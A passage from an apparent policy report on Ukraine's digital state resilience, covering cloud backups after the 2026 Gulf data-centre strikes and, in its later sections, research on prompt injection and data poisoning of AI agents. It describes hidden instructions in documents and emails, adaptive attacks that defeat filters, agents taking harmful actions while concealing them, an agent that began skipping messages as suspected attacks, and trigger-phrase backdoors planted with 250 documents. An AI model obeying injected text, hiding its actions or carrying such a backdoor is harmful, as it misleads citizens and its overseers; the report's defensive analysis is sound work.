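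Because the copy is made daily, Diia could lose up to a day of its own data. According to the English text, Diia could run fully on Amazon's cloud "for 2 days" if its data centres failed, but this may be a mistranslation of "within 2 days". If "for" is correct, the ministry would have only two days to repair a bombed data centre before the service stopped. If "within" is correct, citizens would face a short outage while Diia moved to Amazon's cloud, where it could then run for months.

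Diia's copy would also be of limited use alone, because it couldn't confirm who owns a flat without the property register. The ministry therefore needs to restart Diia together with the Trembita exchange and the most important registers. A test of Diia alone could succeed without revealing this problem.

### Why the Gulf zones failed

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions and usually divide each region into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. If a fire closes one zone, the others should be able to take over. Amazon's region in the United Arab Emirates had three zones.

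On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and another drone exploded near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack disabled two of the three AWS zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The blasts damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the attack disrupted about 60 Amazon services. Several large UAE banks and Careem, a taxi and delivery app, had outages.

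Amazon first expected to restore connectivity within several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. By the end of April it expected recovery to take several months, as Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports. Amazon's whole Bahrain region had gone offline that month after losing a second zone.

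On 15 September Amazon gave up on recovering any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon hasn't published how many customers lost data permanently.

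Zones work well against accidents because accidents rarely happen in two places at once. Suppose each of three zones is down for 0.1% of the year, or about nine hours, and their failures are independent. At least two would be down together for only about 95 seconds a year:

3 × 0.001² × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 95 seconds

Iran attacked both sites on the same day, so they failed together. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Amazon's zones within a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other. This spacing keeps connections between zones fast and protects them from the same fire, but an attack drone can fly many times that distance. The guards, fences and cameras at these sites can stop intruders but not drones.

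The surviving zone may also have had too little capacity. If three equal zones each run at two-thirds of their capacity, any two can carry the full load when the third fails, but one alone can carry only half. Engineers could leave more capacity idle, but customers would pay for it every day, and it wouldn't help if another drone hit the last zone.

Some cloud customers couldn't switch to a region in another country because local law required their data to stay at home. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes government agencies, banks and hospitals that had to wait for local repairs. Ukraine would have had the same problem in 2022 if it had kept its old rule on keeping data in the country.

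At the 2022 conference, Fedorov also said that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud". Iran's drones destroyed part of Amazon's cloud in the Gulf strikes, so this isn't true in general. The strikes don't show that Ukraine made a mistake, since its copies were safe mainly because Russia would have had to attack another country, probably a NATO member, to reach them. A second cloud site in Ukraine, 100 kilometres from the first, would not have had that protection.

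A data centre's other customers can make it a target too. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because Amazon ran US military work there. Amazon declined to discuss that work. Jarnecki (2025), in *European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, asks whether such work makes a data centre a lawful military target and leaves the question to legal experts. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, also uses public cloud services. Ukraine could reduce this risk by keeping its registers and their backups away from sites that run military systems, though cloud companies don't usually tell customers who else uses a building.

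### Data embassies

Estonia keeps copies of critical registers on its own servers in a data centre in Luxembourg, so that its records would survive an occupation. When it regained independence in 1991, it had to work out who had owned property before Soviet rule, and officials told Jarnecki that this experience influenced their plans. A treaty signed in June 2017 protects the space much as diplomatic law protects an embassy, so Luxembourg's police and courts can't search it or seize the servers without Estonia's permission.

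One person involved in creating Estonia's data embassy thought that an Estonian government in exile could use the data, digital identity cards and online voting to keep functioning for about five years. But the embassy ran no live services when Jarnecki studied it and wouldn't take over automatically if the computers in Estonia failed. It protects Estonia well against losing its records, but wouldn't do much for someone who urgently needs a certificate during an outage.

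Ukraine plans to combine this approach with others. The Cabinet of Ministers' *Концепція розвитку хмарних послуг в Україні на період 2026–2031 років*, a draft plan whose approval date is still blank, proposes a national cloud in underground or fortified data centres inside Ukraine. The most important data would also be copied to data embassies, which could be in Ukrainian diplomatic buildings or in data centres that a partner country protects by treaty.

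Under international law, a diplomatic building remains the host country's territory. The draft makes the common mistake of treating it as the sovereign territory of the country that uses it. The 1961 Vienna Convention does forbid the host's officials to enter without permission, so a server in an embassy basement has practical protection similar to what sovereign territory would give it. An embassy is therefore a sensible place for an encrypted backup, but an ordinary one has less space, power and cooling than a data centre, which makes it a poor place to run Diia.

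A treaty with the host country also doesn't end a data embassy's dependence on its suppliers. If Ukraine rented an American company's cloud in Luxembourg, the United States could still give the company orders, even if Luxembourg promised not to touch the data. Estonia reduces this risk by using its own equipment.

### Orders from foreign courts and governments

The CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control when they receive a valid order, even if the servers are in another country. American officials normally need a judge's warrant to read the contents of someone's files, and the company can challenge the order in court.

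Jarnecki thinks people often overstate this risk, and the Act does have real limits. Amazon supported his project, but he says he did the research independently. Some risk remains. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's approval, though he added that this had never happened.

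Encryption is the best protection for a backup. If only Ukraine has the key, Amazon can give a court nothing but scrambled data, and the CLOUD Act doesn't require companies to decrypt data they have no key for. Encryption works less well once Ukraine starts running Diia on Amazon's computers, because a computer normally has to decrypt a record to search or change it. Special chips can keep the data hidden from the cloud company while the computer works on it, but then Ukraine has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

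Sanctions and export controls may be a bigger threat to continuity, because a government can use them to stop a service. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The United States has so far been one of Ukraine's main supporters, so an order against Diia seems unlikely. Ukraine still has to plan for it, because American policy towards the war has changed suddenly before.

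### When suppliers limit wartime service

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has kept Ukrainian soldiers, hospitals and local authorities online since 2022. SpaceX has also limited how Ukraine uses it. Musk has said he refused a request in 2022 to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine using Starlink to control drones.

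Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had gone further in autumn 2022 and ordered staff to cut coverage where Ukrainian troops were advancing. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Even if that report is wrong, a private company decided where and for what purpose an army could use its network.

SpaceX's power to disconnect terminals has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 the company began blocking terminals that Ukraine hadn't registered, which cut off Russian units that had obtained them through other countries. A supplier with this power can also disconnect its own customers.

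In March 2025, after a public quarrel between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, the US government paused military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended Ukraine's access to images through an American programme. The US agreed to resume intelligence sharing on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia. The government, not Maxar, had decided to suspend access to the images. The government was paying for that access, so a contract between Ukraine and Maxar might have given Ukraine more protection.

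Amazon's help to Ukraine had cost the company about $75 million by December 2022. Ukraine could hardly have negotiated better terms in the first days of the war. But a provider can stop a free service more easily than a paid one, so Ukraine should keep the most important copies of its data under contracts with long notice periods and a clear right to take the data out.

Cloud companies told Jarnecki that they wouldn't switch off governments' national security services, and he found no case in which one had done so on its own initiative. In September 2025, five months after he finished collecting evidence, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people would support that decision, but it means governments can no longer assume that cloud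 companies will always keep serving a country at war.

None of these cases involved a civilian state service like Diia, and suppliers would probably be more reluctant to cut off a service that issues birth certificates than one used for drones. The cases are therefore better evidence of how quickly a supplier can cut off service than of how likely it is to do so. Changing cloud companies can take months, so a ministry has to arrange an alternative beforehand.

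### Siaivo and the computing centre

Ukraine is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign AI with a national language model, Siaivo ("radiance"). The digital ministry is developing it with Kyivstar, building on Google's open-weight model Gemma. Developers can train an open-weight model further on Ukrainian text and examples, then keep the finished files. The plan was to train Siaivo on Google's computers and later run it on Ukrainian ones.

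Siaivo hasn't yet visibly changed what citizens use, since Diia.AI was still running on Gemini in May 2026. The ministry also wants to build a computing centre with Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips for advanced AI, but this is still only a plan.

If Diia.AI moved to Siaivo on Ukrainian computers, Google could no longer stop it by closing an account. Citizens' questions wouldn't have to leave the country, and the ministry could decide when to change the model. The ministry could test each new version before release and go back to the old one if the answers got worse.

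Ukraine would still depend on Google, which decides whether to release better versions of Gemma and on what terms. The licence for Gemma 3, the version in ePermit, lets Google restrict uses that it believes break its rules. Google would struggle to enforce a restriction on model files held on a disconnected Ukrainian server, but a ministry shouldn't plan to run a public service in breach of a licence.

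The plan would also make the state more dependent on Kyivstar, whose parent company, VEON, is foreign. An intruder like the one in 2023 might be able to alter the model. The ministry could limit this risk by keeping its own copy of each approved version and checking that nobody has changed the files.

A large computing centre would need Nvidia's chips, spare parts and software, and the United States controls exports of the most powerful chips. It would also need a lot of electricity in a country whose power stations Russia keeps attacking. Putting all of Ukraine's AI computing in one building would give Russia a valuable target.

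Answering citizens' questions doesn't require such a building. Gemma 3's largest version has 27 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one large AI chip. Portal users had sent 2 million messages by June 2026, an average of roughly 7,000 a day. One server with eight such chips could probably answer them all, using about 10 kilowatts of power.

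The Diia app needs more computing capacity. If 3 million people each sent it five messages a month, it would receive about 500,000 a day, or six a second on average and many more at busy times. Several servers might still be enough if most replies were short. These rough estimates suggest that Ukraine could keep emergency copies of a model in a few cities, each with a generator, long before it finished a national centre. Training a new model takes far more computing power, but it can be postponed during a blackout.

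A model that Ukraine controls still has to answer correctly. The ministry should test Gemini and Siaivo on the same questions, with graders who don't know which model wrote each reply. If Siaivo does much worse, the ministry could use Gemini on normal days and keep Siaivo for emergencies, or skip Siaivo and switch to fixed forms when Gemini fails.

### Choosing where to keep what

Foreign clouds are far from the war, have large reserves of computing power and employ engineers who repair the equipment. They also cost less to set up than a new data centre. Their main disadvantage is that Ukraine can't force a foreign company to keep providing the service. Ukraine also needs international connections to reach them, but it borders several friendly countries and can use cables through more than one.

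Domestic hosting keeps data under Ukrainian law and lets services keep running if international links fail. According to dev.ua, Ukrainian cloud companies argued in April 2025 that moving state data to Amazon, Microsoft and Google violated the country's digital sovereignty. These companies sell competing services, but they are right that a state loses some control when it stores its records with a foreign company. They have a weaker answer to the physical risk of hosting in Ukraine. The Russian strikes of September 2026 damaged data centres, and bunkers take years to build. The UAE is now considering underground sites too, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

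The table compares each choice with a mixed approach, in which Ukraine runs services at home and keeps encrypted copies abroad that it can start in an emergency. The entries are judgements based on the cases above.

| Threat | Foreign cloud | Domestic hosting | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | Safe unless Russia attacks the host country | Servers are within range, though bunkers and distance between sites help | Home site may fail, but Ukraine can restart from abroad |
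| Occupation | Data stay out of Russian hands if Ukraine disables local administrators' accounts | Russian forces may seize the servers and pressure staff for passwords | Ukraine can cut off the captured site and use the foreign copy |
| Foreign order | May force the company to hand over data or stop work | Mainly affects imported chips and software | Can stop access to the foreign copy, but can't reveal its contents without the key |
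| Supplier withdrawal | Service may stop at once | Updates and spare parts run out gradually | Home site keeps running while Ukraine finds another place for the copy |
| Contractor breach | One stolen account may open everything | One stolen account may open everything | Helps only if no contractor can reach every copy |
| Power loss | Servers keep running, but people still need working phones and masts | Servers need generators and fuel as well | Foreign copy can take over, but people still need working phones and masts |

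The mixture is the best choice for most state services, but it protects least against a contractor breach. Copies in five countries would not stop an intruder whose stolen password worked in all of them. Ukrainian investigators said the attackers who defaced government websites in January 2022 had used a private company's administrator access. Kitsoft, which had built many of the sites and later built Diia.AI, confirmed that attackers had damaged its systems.

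Suppose the yearly chance of losing the home copy of a register is 5% and the chance of losing the foreign copy is 1%. If these losses are independent, Ukraine would have a 0.05% chance of losing both in a year. Adding a 0.5% chance that an intruder gets a password for both copies raises the total to about 0.55%, eleven times as high. At least one copy should therefore be offline or managed by administrators who have no access to the others.

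A mixture also creates a risk that the property register will split into two versions, which might name different owners for the same flat. This would happen if a broken cable separated the two sites and both accepted changes, so only one site should be able to record changes at any time. The Justice Ministry would have to decide in advance who can move that power abroad, and how to make sure the old site has stopped recording changes.

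All this costs money and needs skilled people. When the digital ministry surveyed public bodies in December 2025, 35% named limited money as an obstacle to using the cloud and 31% named a shortage of staff, according to the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine. Ukraine therefore can't give every system the same protection. A property or civil status register needs frequent copies and a tested way to run abroad, while a weekly backup is probably enough for a website that explains how to apply for a fishing permit.

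The draft plan schedules new legal rules and institutions for 2026–2028 and the wider rollout of backups in separate locations for 2029–2031. The most important registers need those backups sooner. The digital ministry could start now by having Ukrainian staff restart one of these registers from its foreign copy without the cloud company's help. It should record how long this takes, how many recent entries are missing, and whether a clerk in Dnipro can open the restarted register.

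## Experiments on attacks against AI agents

Copying a register abroad protects it from missiles, but not from an attacker who tricks the state's own AI agent into misusing it. The attacker may be able to do this without a password, using only text that the agent will read. Researchers and volunteers have tried to trick AI agents this way hundreds of thousands of times since 2025. The results help show which official acts a state could safely let an agent start.

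### How a document becomes an instruction

A language model receives the ministry's rules, the citizen's question and any attached document as one long text, with no barrier between commands and contents, and predicts what should come next. A sentence in the document that reads like an order can therefore change what the model does. A well-built database prevents this by keeping commands separate from contents. If someone enters a surname that looks like a command, the database stores it as a surname.

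In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argues that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. They can mark which text is data, or train the model to prioritise the operator's instructions. Both methods make an attack less likely to work, but the model still processes instructions and data in the same way.

Suppose a town lets residents book stalls at its summer fair through an AI agent. A resident asks for a small stall and attaches her caterer's menu. In a direct attack, the resident types text meant to make the agent waive the fee. In an indirect attack, the caterer hides an instruction in the menu, in white text on a white page, for any AI reading it to book the largest stall. The resident can't see the instruction and later gets a large bill.

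Indirect attacks are usually more dangerous because they use someone else's access rights. A user who attacks Diia.AI directly, as many did when trying it out, should reach only her own records if its permission checks work. An instruction hidden in a document uses the login and consent of whoever opened the document. Models also seem to resist indirect attacks less well. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when users typed the attack, but failed more often when it arrived through tools or outside content.

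Ukraine's ePermit service already uses models to process applicants' scanned documents, so an applicant could hide a line recommending approval in a scan. An official makes the final decision but might not notice anything odd. Diia.AI mostly processes what users type, which gives outsiders fewer ways to insert instructions. However, it also looks up register records, and some of these contain text that people chose themselves, such as company names.

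### Attackers who adapt

Developers have often tested their defences against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. In one method, a program tried attack texts, scored how close each came to working, kept the best and had a language model write variations of them. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 people.

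Adapted attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences make the user's request clearer to the model, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the request after the document. These let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a model trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2% with the fixed list to 96% with adapted attacks.

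Separate filters, which scan text for signs of an attack, did little better. The adapted attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the attack texts that got through looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block messages from honest people.

The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and often let them see a filter's confidence score. Someone attacking Diia.AI from outside would see only its replies. But the human contestants had less information than the attack program and still did better. On a selection of the tasks, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together broke every one. A ministry should therefore give little weight to a supplier's near-zero failure rate unless skilled people have tried to break that particular system.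 Filters are still worth having, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### A contest with hidden instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Contestants hid text in an email, file or web page that an agent would read while doing a normal job. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent summarising a user's emails mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The same kind of attack could make a citizen miss a tax deadline.

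The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count. Agents that call other software, as Diia.AI does, were the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 4.8%.

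The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants weren't running out of ways to attack. Skill also mattered. One person wrote a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A state that employed one such person could do more damage than we would expect from the average success rate.

Contestants knew more than a real attacker usually would, because they could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The researchers include staff of several companies whose models they tested, but the contest hid the models' names from participants, which made favouritism harder.

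The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others, including the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Diia.AI may use neither version, but the difference between them is a good reason for the digital ministry to repeat its security tests each time Google changes the model.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

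Newer models resist these attacks much better. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attack in 480 got through against Astra, compared with one in 27 against Sol. But OpenAI had trained Astra using the same kind of automated attacker, so the model may do worse against an unfamiliar one.

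Gray Swan's benchmark provides an outside check. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results on it for two Anthropic models, and Anthropic calls a third, Mythos 5.1, its most robust model so far on this benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an older Gray Swan test. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, clicking and typing on a screen.

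| Model | Test | Success in one attempt | Success within several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 27.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 5.5% within 15 |
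| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 8.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 2.0% within 15 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures may not be strictly comparable, because the companies may have used different versions of the benchmark or different safeguards. The benchmark also reuses attacks from earlier contests, so it is the kind of fixed list that Nasr and colleagues warn about. A skilled person attacking Opus 5 for a month might do much better than 2%.

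Repeated attempts help an attacker, though by less than simple multiplication suggests. If each attempt has the same chance p of working and the attempts are independent, then:

Chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5 would give an attacker a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios resisted almost every attack while others were easy to exploit. The digital ministry would therefore learn little from an average across services, because an attacker will look for the weakest one.

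Safeguards in the software around a model can make attacks much less likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that in tests of a browser agent, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. But some safeguards work much better than others. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser, older safeguards reduced the success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

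### Six thousand failed emails

A public challenge produced an even more encouraging result. In February 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent a file of secrets and an email address, and invited strangers to make it reveal the file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of security instructions. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and nobody had obtained the secret.

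Zero successes in 6,000 attempts don't prove that the success rate is zero. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of working, the chance that all 6,000 would fail is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰. This stays above 5% as long as p is below about 0.05%, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.05% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 2 million attempts would produce about 1,000 successes.

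Diia's portal had received about 2 million messages by June, but most of them can't have been serious attacks. If 1% were, a success rate of 0.05%, the highest that fits the result, would mean ten successful attacks. The true number could also be zero.

The attempts weren't independent, however. One person sent 20 variations of a message in four minutes, and many contestants probably tried the same familiar tricks. The agent also kept a memory. At around the 500th email, it noted that the volume suggested a security exercise and began skipping messages as likely attacks. Later contestants therefore faced an unusually suspicious agent.

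The next table shows how the limit changes if the 6,000 emails amount to fewer independent tests. The figure of 100 distinct ideas is only an illustration.

| Independent tests | Highest rate that fits zero successes | Successes in 2 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000, one for each email | 0.05% | 1,000 |
| 2,000, one for each person | 0.15% | 3,000 |
| 100, one for each distinct idea | 2.95% | 59,000 |

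Even a perfect count wouldn't apply directly to a state service. According to the rules on the challenge's website, hackmyclaw, contestants could attack only by email, normally got no reply to a failed attempt, and competed for $1,000. They therefore had little feedback to learn from and little to gain. Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker with 20 exchanges would be more dangerous than someone sending 20 variations at once.

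The agent's task was also unusually easy to defend. It had one secret, its instructions named the file, and it had no good reason to send that file to anyone. Diia.AI issues documents routinely, so an attacker would try to make it perform a normal task for the wrong person or with the wrong details. The setting also matters a great deal. Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 emails, but when it used a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts against it succeeded.

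Although no secret leaked, the challenge interrupted the agent's work. Google suspended the agent's email account for three days because of the flood of messages, and Irarrázaval had to restart the agent several times because it kept skipping emails. In a state service, citizens would have lost access. An agent that has learned to expect attacks may also turn away a frightened person who writes in an unusual way.

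### Poisoned training data

Unlike prompt injection, which targets a finished model, data poisoning can begin before the model exists. An attacker plants documents where developers are likely to collect training text, hoping the model will learn a hidden behaviour from them. Propagandists exploit a similar weakness when they put false stories online for chatbots to pick up.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many documents it takes to poison a model. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully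 poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German, and when they further trained existing models to answer harmful requests after a trigger.

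Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers didn't test whether it survives the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. The study therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model misstate the rules on housing compensation. A trigger also has to appear in the conversation, so an attacker who types it may disrupt only their own chat.

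The result still matters for Siaivo, Ukraine's planned national model, because its developers can't rely on the amount of clean Ukrainian text to dilute a few hundred poisoned documents. If they checked a random 1% of the documents, they would find only two or three of 250 poisoned ones. Recording where each document came from would help more, because developers could then remove everything from a source that turned out to be hostile.

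Reference documents are probably an easier target for an attacker who has already broken into a ministry, because the attacker wouldn't have to train anything or choose a trigger. Leksa answers from texts that the Justice Ministry's staff have checked, and changing the text about one service could affect every later answer about it. The ministry could require a second person to approve each change, and could keep old versions for staff to restore.

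### Limiting what a tricked model can do

The most reliable defences are designed on the assumption that some attacks on the model will succeed, and they limit what the attacker gains. The town with the summer fair could start by blocking the agent's access to other residents' bookings and the town's accounts, since the agent only needs to request one booking for one resident.

David C relays a stricter version of this idea, in which a model that reads someone's text temporarily has only that person's rights. The agent could do nothing while reading the menu, because the caterer has no rights to act. The Record reports that someone who made one such proposal admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

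The town can avoid some of that loss by using two models. One reads the menu but can't act, and may pass on only a few facts in a fixed format, such as the number of dishes and whether the caterer needs electricity. The other makes the booking from the resident's request and those facts, without receiving the menu. The hidden line could still make the first model report the wrong number of dishes, but it couldn't get a larger stall booked.

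CaMeL, a design of this kind published in 2025 by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, draws up a plan from the user's request before any model reads untrusted text. Ordinary software then tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action. CaMeL completed 77% of the office-style tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. For a state service, losing about one in 12 of the tasks that the ordinary agent could do would be a modest drawback if citizens could use a form for those tasks instead.

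An ordinary program should also check each action against fixed rules. The town's program could refuse any stall larger than the resident selected, and Diia's could send an income certificate only to the account of the person it describes. Such rules would make a general office assistant far less useful, because its users may want almost anything. They would restrict Diia much less, because it offers a limited number of services and the details each one needs are already known.

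Another safeguard is to have agents ask the citizen for confirmation before acting. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and gave some of them a policy on when to ask the user first. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, it cut the rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI didn't report how many extra questions users had to answer.

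In those tests the policy was an instruction to the model, which an attacker may be able to override. In the contest run by Gray Swan, thousands of successful attacks also left no sign in the agent's reply, so a confirmation message written by the model could describe a small stall while the agent booked a large one. The program that carries out the booking should write the message instead, from the details it is about to use.

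People also stop reading confirmation screens if they see too many. The town could skip the screen for questions about opening hours and show it only before a booking that costs money.

Logs help to catch attacks that get through. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their texts, so a run of failed actions may reveal them before they succeed. The logs should record what the model read as well as what it did, or investigators won't find the hidden instruction. This would reduce privacy, because the logs would contain citizens' documents, and it would make the logs worth stealing.

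Finally, the town should make bookings easy to cancel. A state can't always make official acts easy to cancel, but it could wait a day before a register change takes effect and notify the citizen through another channel. If the citizen needs the change at once, a clerk should be able to waive the delay after checking the citizen's identity in person.

### Whether a model should start official acts

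Because better training alone hasn't stopped these attacks, Dziemian and colleagues think the whole system should be designed to restrict what agents can do and to keep untrusted text away from decisions about actions. David C recommends similar designs, but adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Willison accepts that newer models are much harder to trick, but still advises against using them where an attack could do irreversible damage.

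Both camps accept that an attacker will sometimes trick the model. They disagree mainly over whether fixed rules can keep the consequences small. Rules can do this for an income certificate, because a program can check that it goes to the right person, and the worst remaining mistake is a certificate for the wrong year. But no simple rule can check whether ePermit's recommendation on a veterinary licence is right, because ePermit uses the model to help judge documents that are hard to check by rule.

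They also differ over how much harm to accept. A private company can refund its customers when an agent makes a mistake, and customers can go elsewhere, but citizens can't choose another property register. Someone who has never used Diia.AI could suffer if an agent changed an entry about her flat, so saving each user a few minutes is a weak reason to take that risk.

Clarifying who starts the act resolves part of the disagreement. If Diia.AI fills in an address form, an ordinary program displays the exact entry, and the citizen signs it, the citizen has started the act and the model has only saved her some typing. A sceptic should be able to accept this, because an attacker who manipulated the model would still have to deceive the citizen. The argument fails if she signs without reading, and it doesn't apply to an agent that acts while she is absent.

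On the present evidence, Diia could safely let a model fetch read-only documents and prepare forms. It shouldn't let a model change a register without a signature on a screen that the model can't alter. The planned voice service for registering cars and addresses could meet this condition. A refusal of a licence or benefit should still come from an official who has read the documents.

### What the tests leave out

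The experiments measure how often attacks succeed but don't show how common they are. In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection on a large scale, though it expected them to put significant time and money into it. That was a year ago, and Russia has stronger reasons than most attackers to try it on a Ukrainian service.

A Russian intelligence service would also work differently from a contestant. It could rent access to the same model, rehearse for months and use its best attack once, on the night of a missile strike. Gray Swan's contestants controlled one piece of text and had a single turn, whereas a real attacker might already have a notary's password and could plant text in a register that the agent treats as reliable.

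Irarrázaval mentions research suggesting that models are more vulnerable in languages other than English, because their safety training contains fewer examples in those languages. The digital ministry therefore can't assume that results from tests in English will hold when people write to Diia.AI in Ukrainian, or in a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.

Laboratory tests also usually examine a system that is working properly. During an attack, Diia might be running on a backup model with its filters down, while the staff who read the logs were busy restoring a register. The backup model could be much easier to trick. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their successful attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, compared with 2.5% on Opus 4.5. If the ministry keeps Siaivo or another model as a backup, it should test that model as thoroughly as the main one and give it fewer powers.

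The ministry could get more relevant evidence by holding its own contest on a copy of Diia filled with invented citizens' records. Contestants should be able to write in Ukrainian, attach documents and have long conversations, and some should know how the gateway works. The organisers could switch off one layer of defence at a time and count successful attacks separately for each service. They should also count how many ordinary requests the defences block, since a service that stopped every attack but also turned away half its citizens would be no use in a war.

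## Impersonation, propaganda and false answers

Attackers can also mislead citizens without tricking a state AI agent, by impersonating the state or publishing false stories where a chatbot will find them. Both are information attacks, which use false or forged messages to change what people believe about the state or its services.

### Pretending to be the state

On 14 January 2022, attackers posted a message in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish on dozens of Ukrainian government websites, telling visitors that their personal data had become public and that they should expect the worst. Polish speakers noticed that the Polish was clumsy, so the attackers may have wanted people to blame Poland. Ukrainian officials replied that no personal data had leaked, but in 2024 American prosecutors alleged that Russian hackers had stolen sensitive data, including patients' health records, in the same operation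 and offered it for sale. Officials should deny a leak only after investigators have looked for one.

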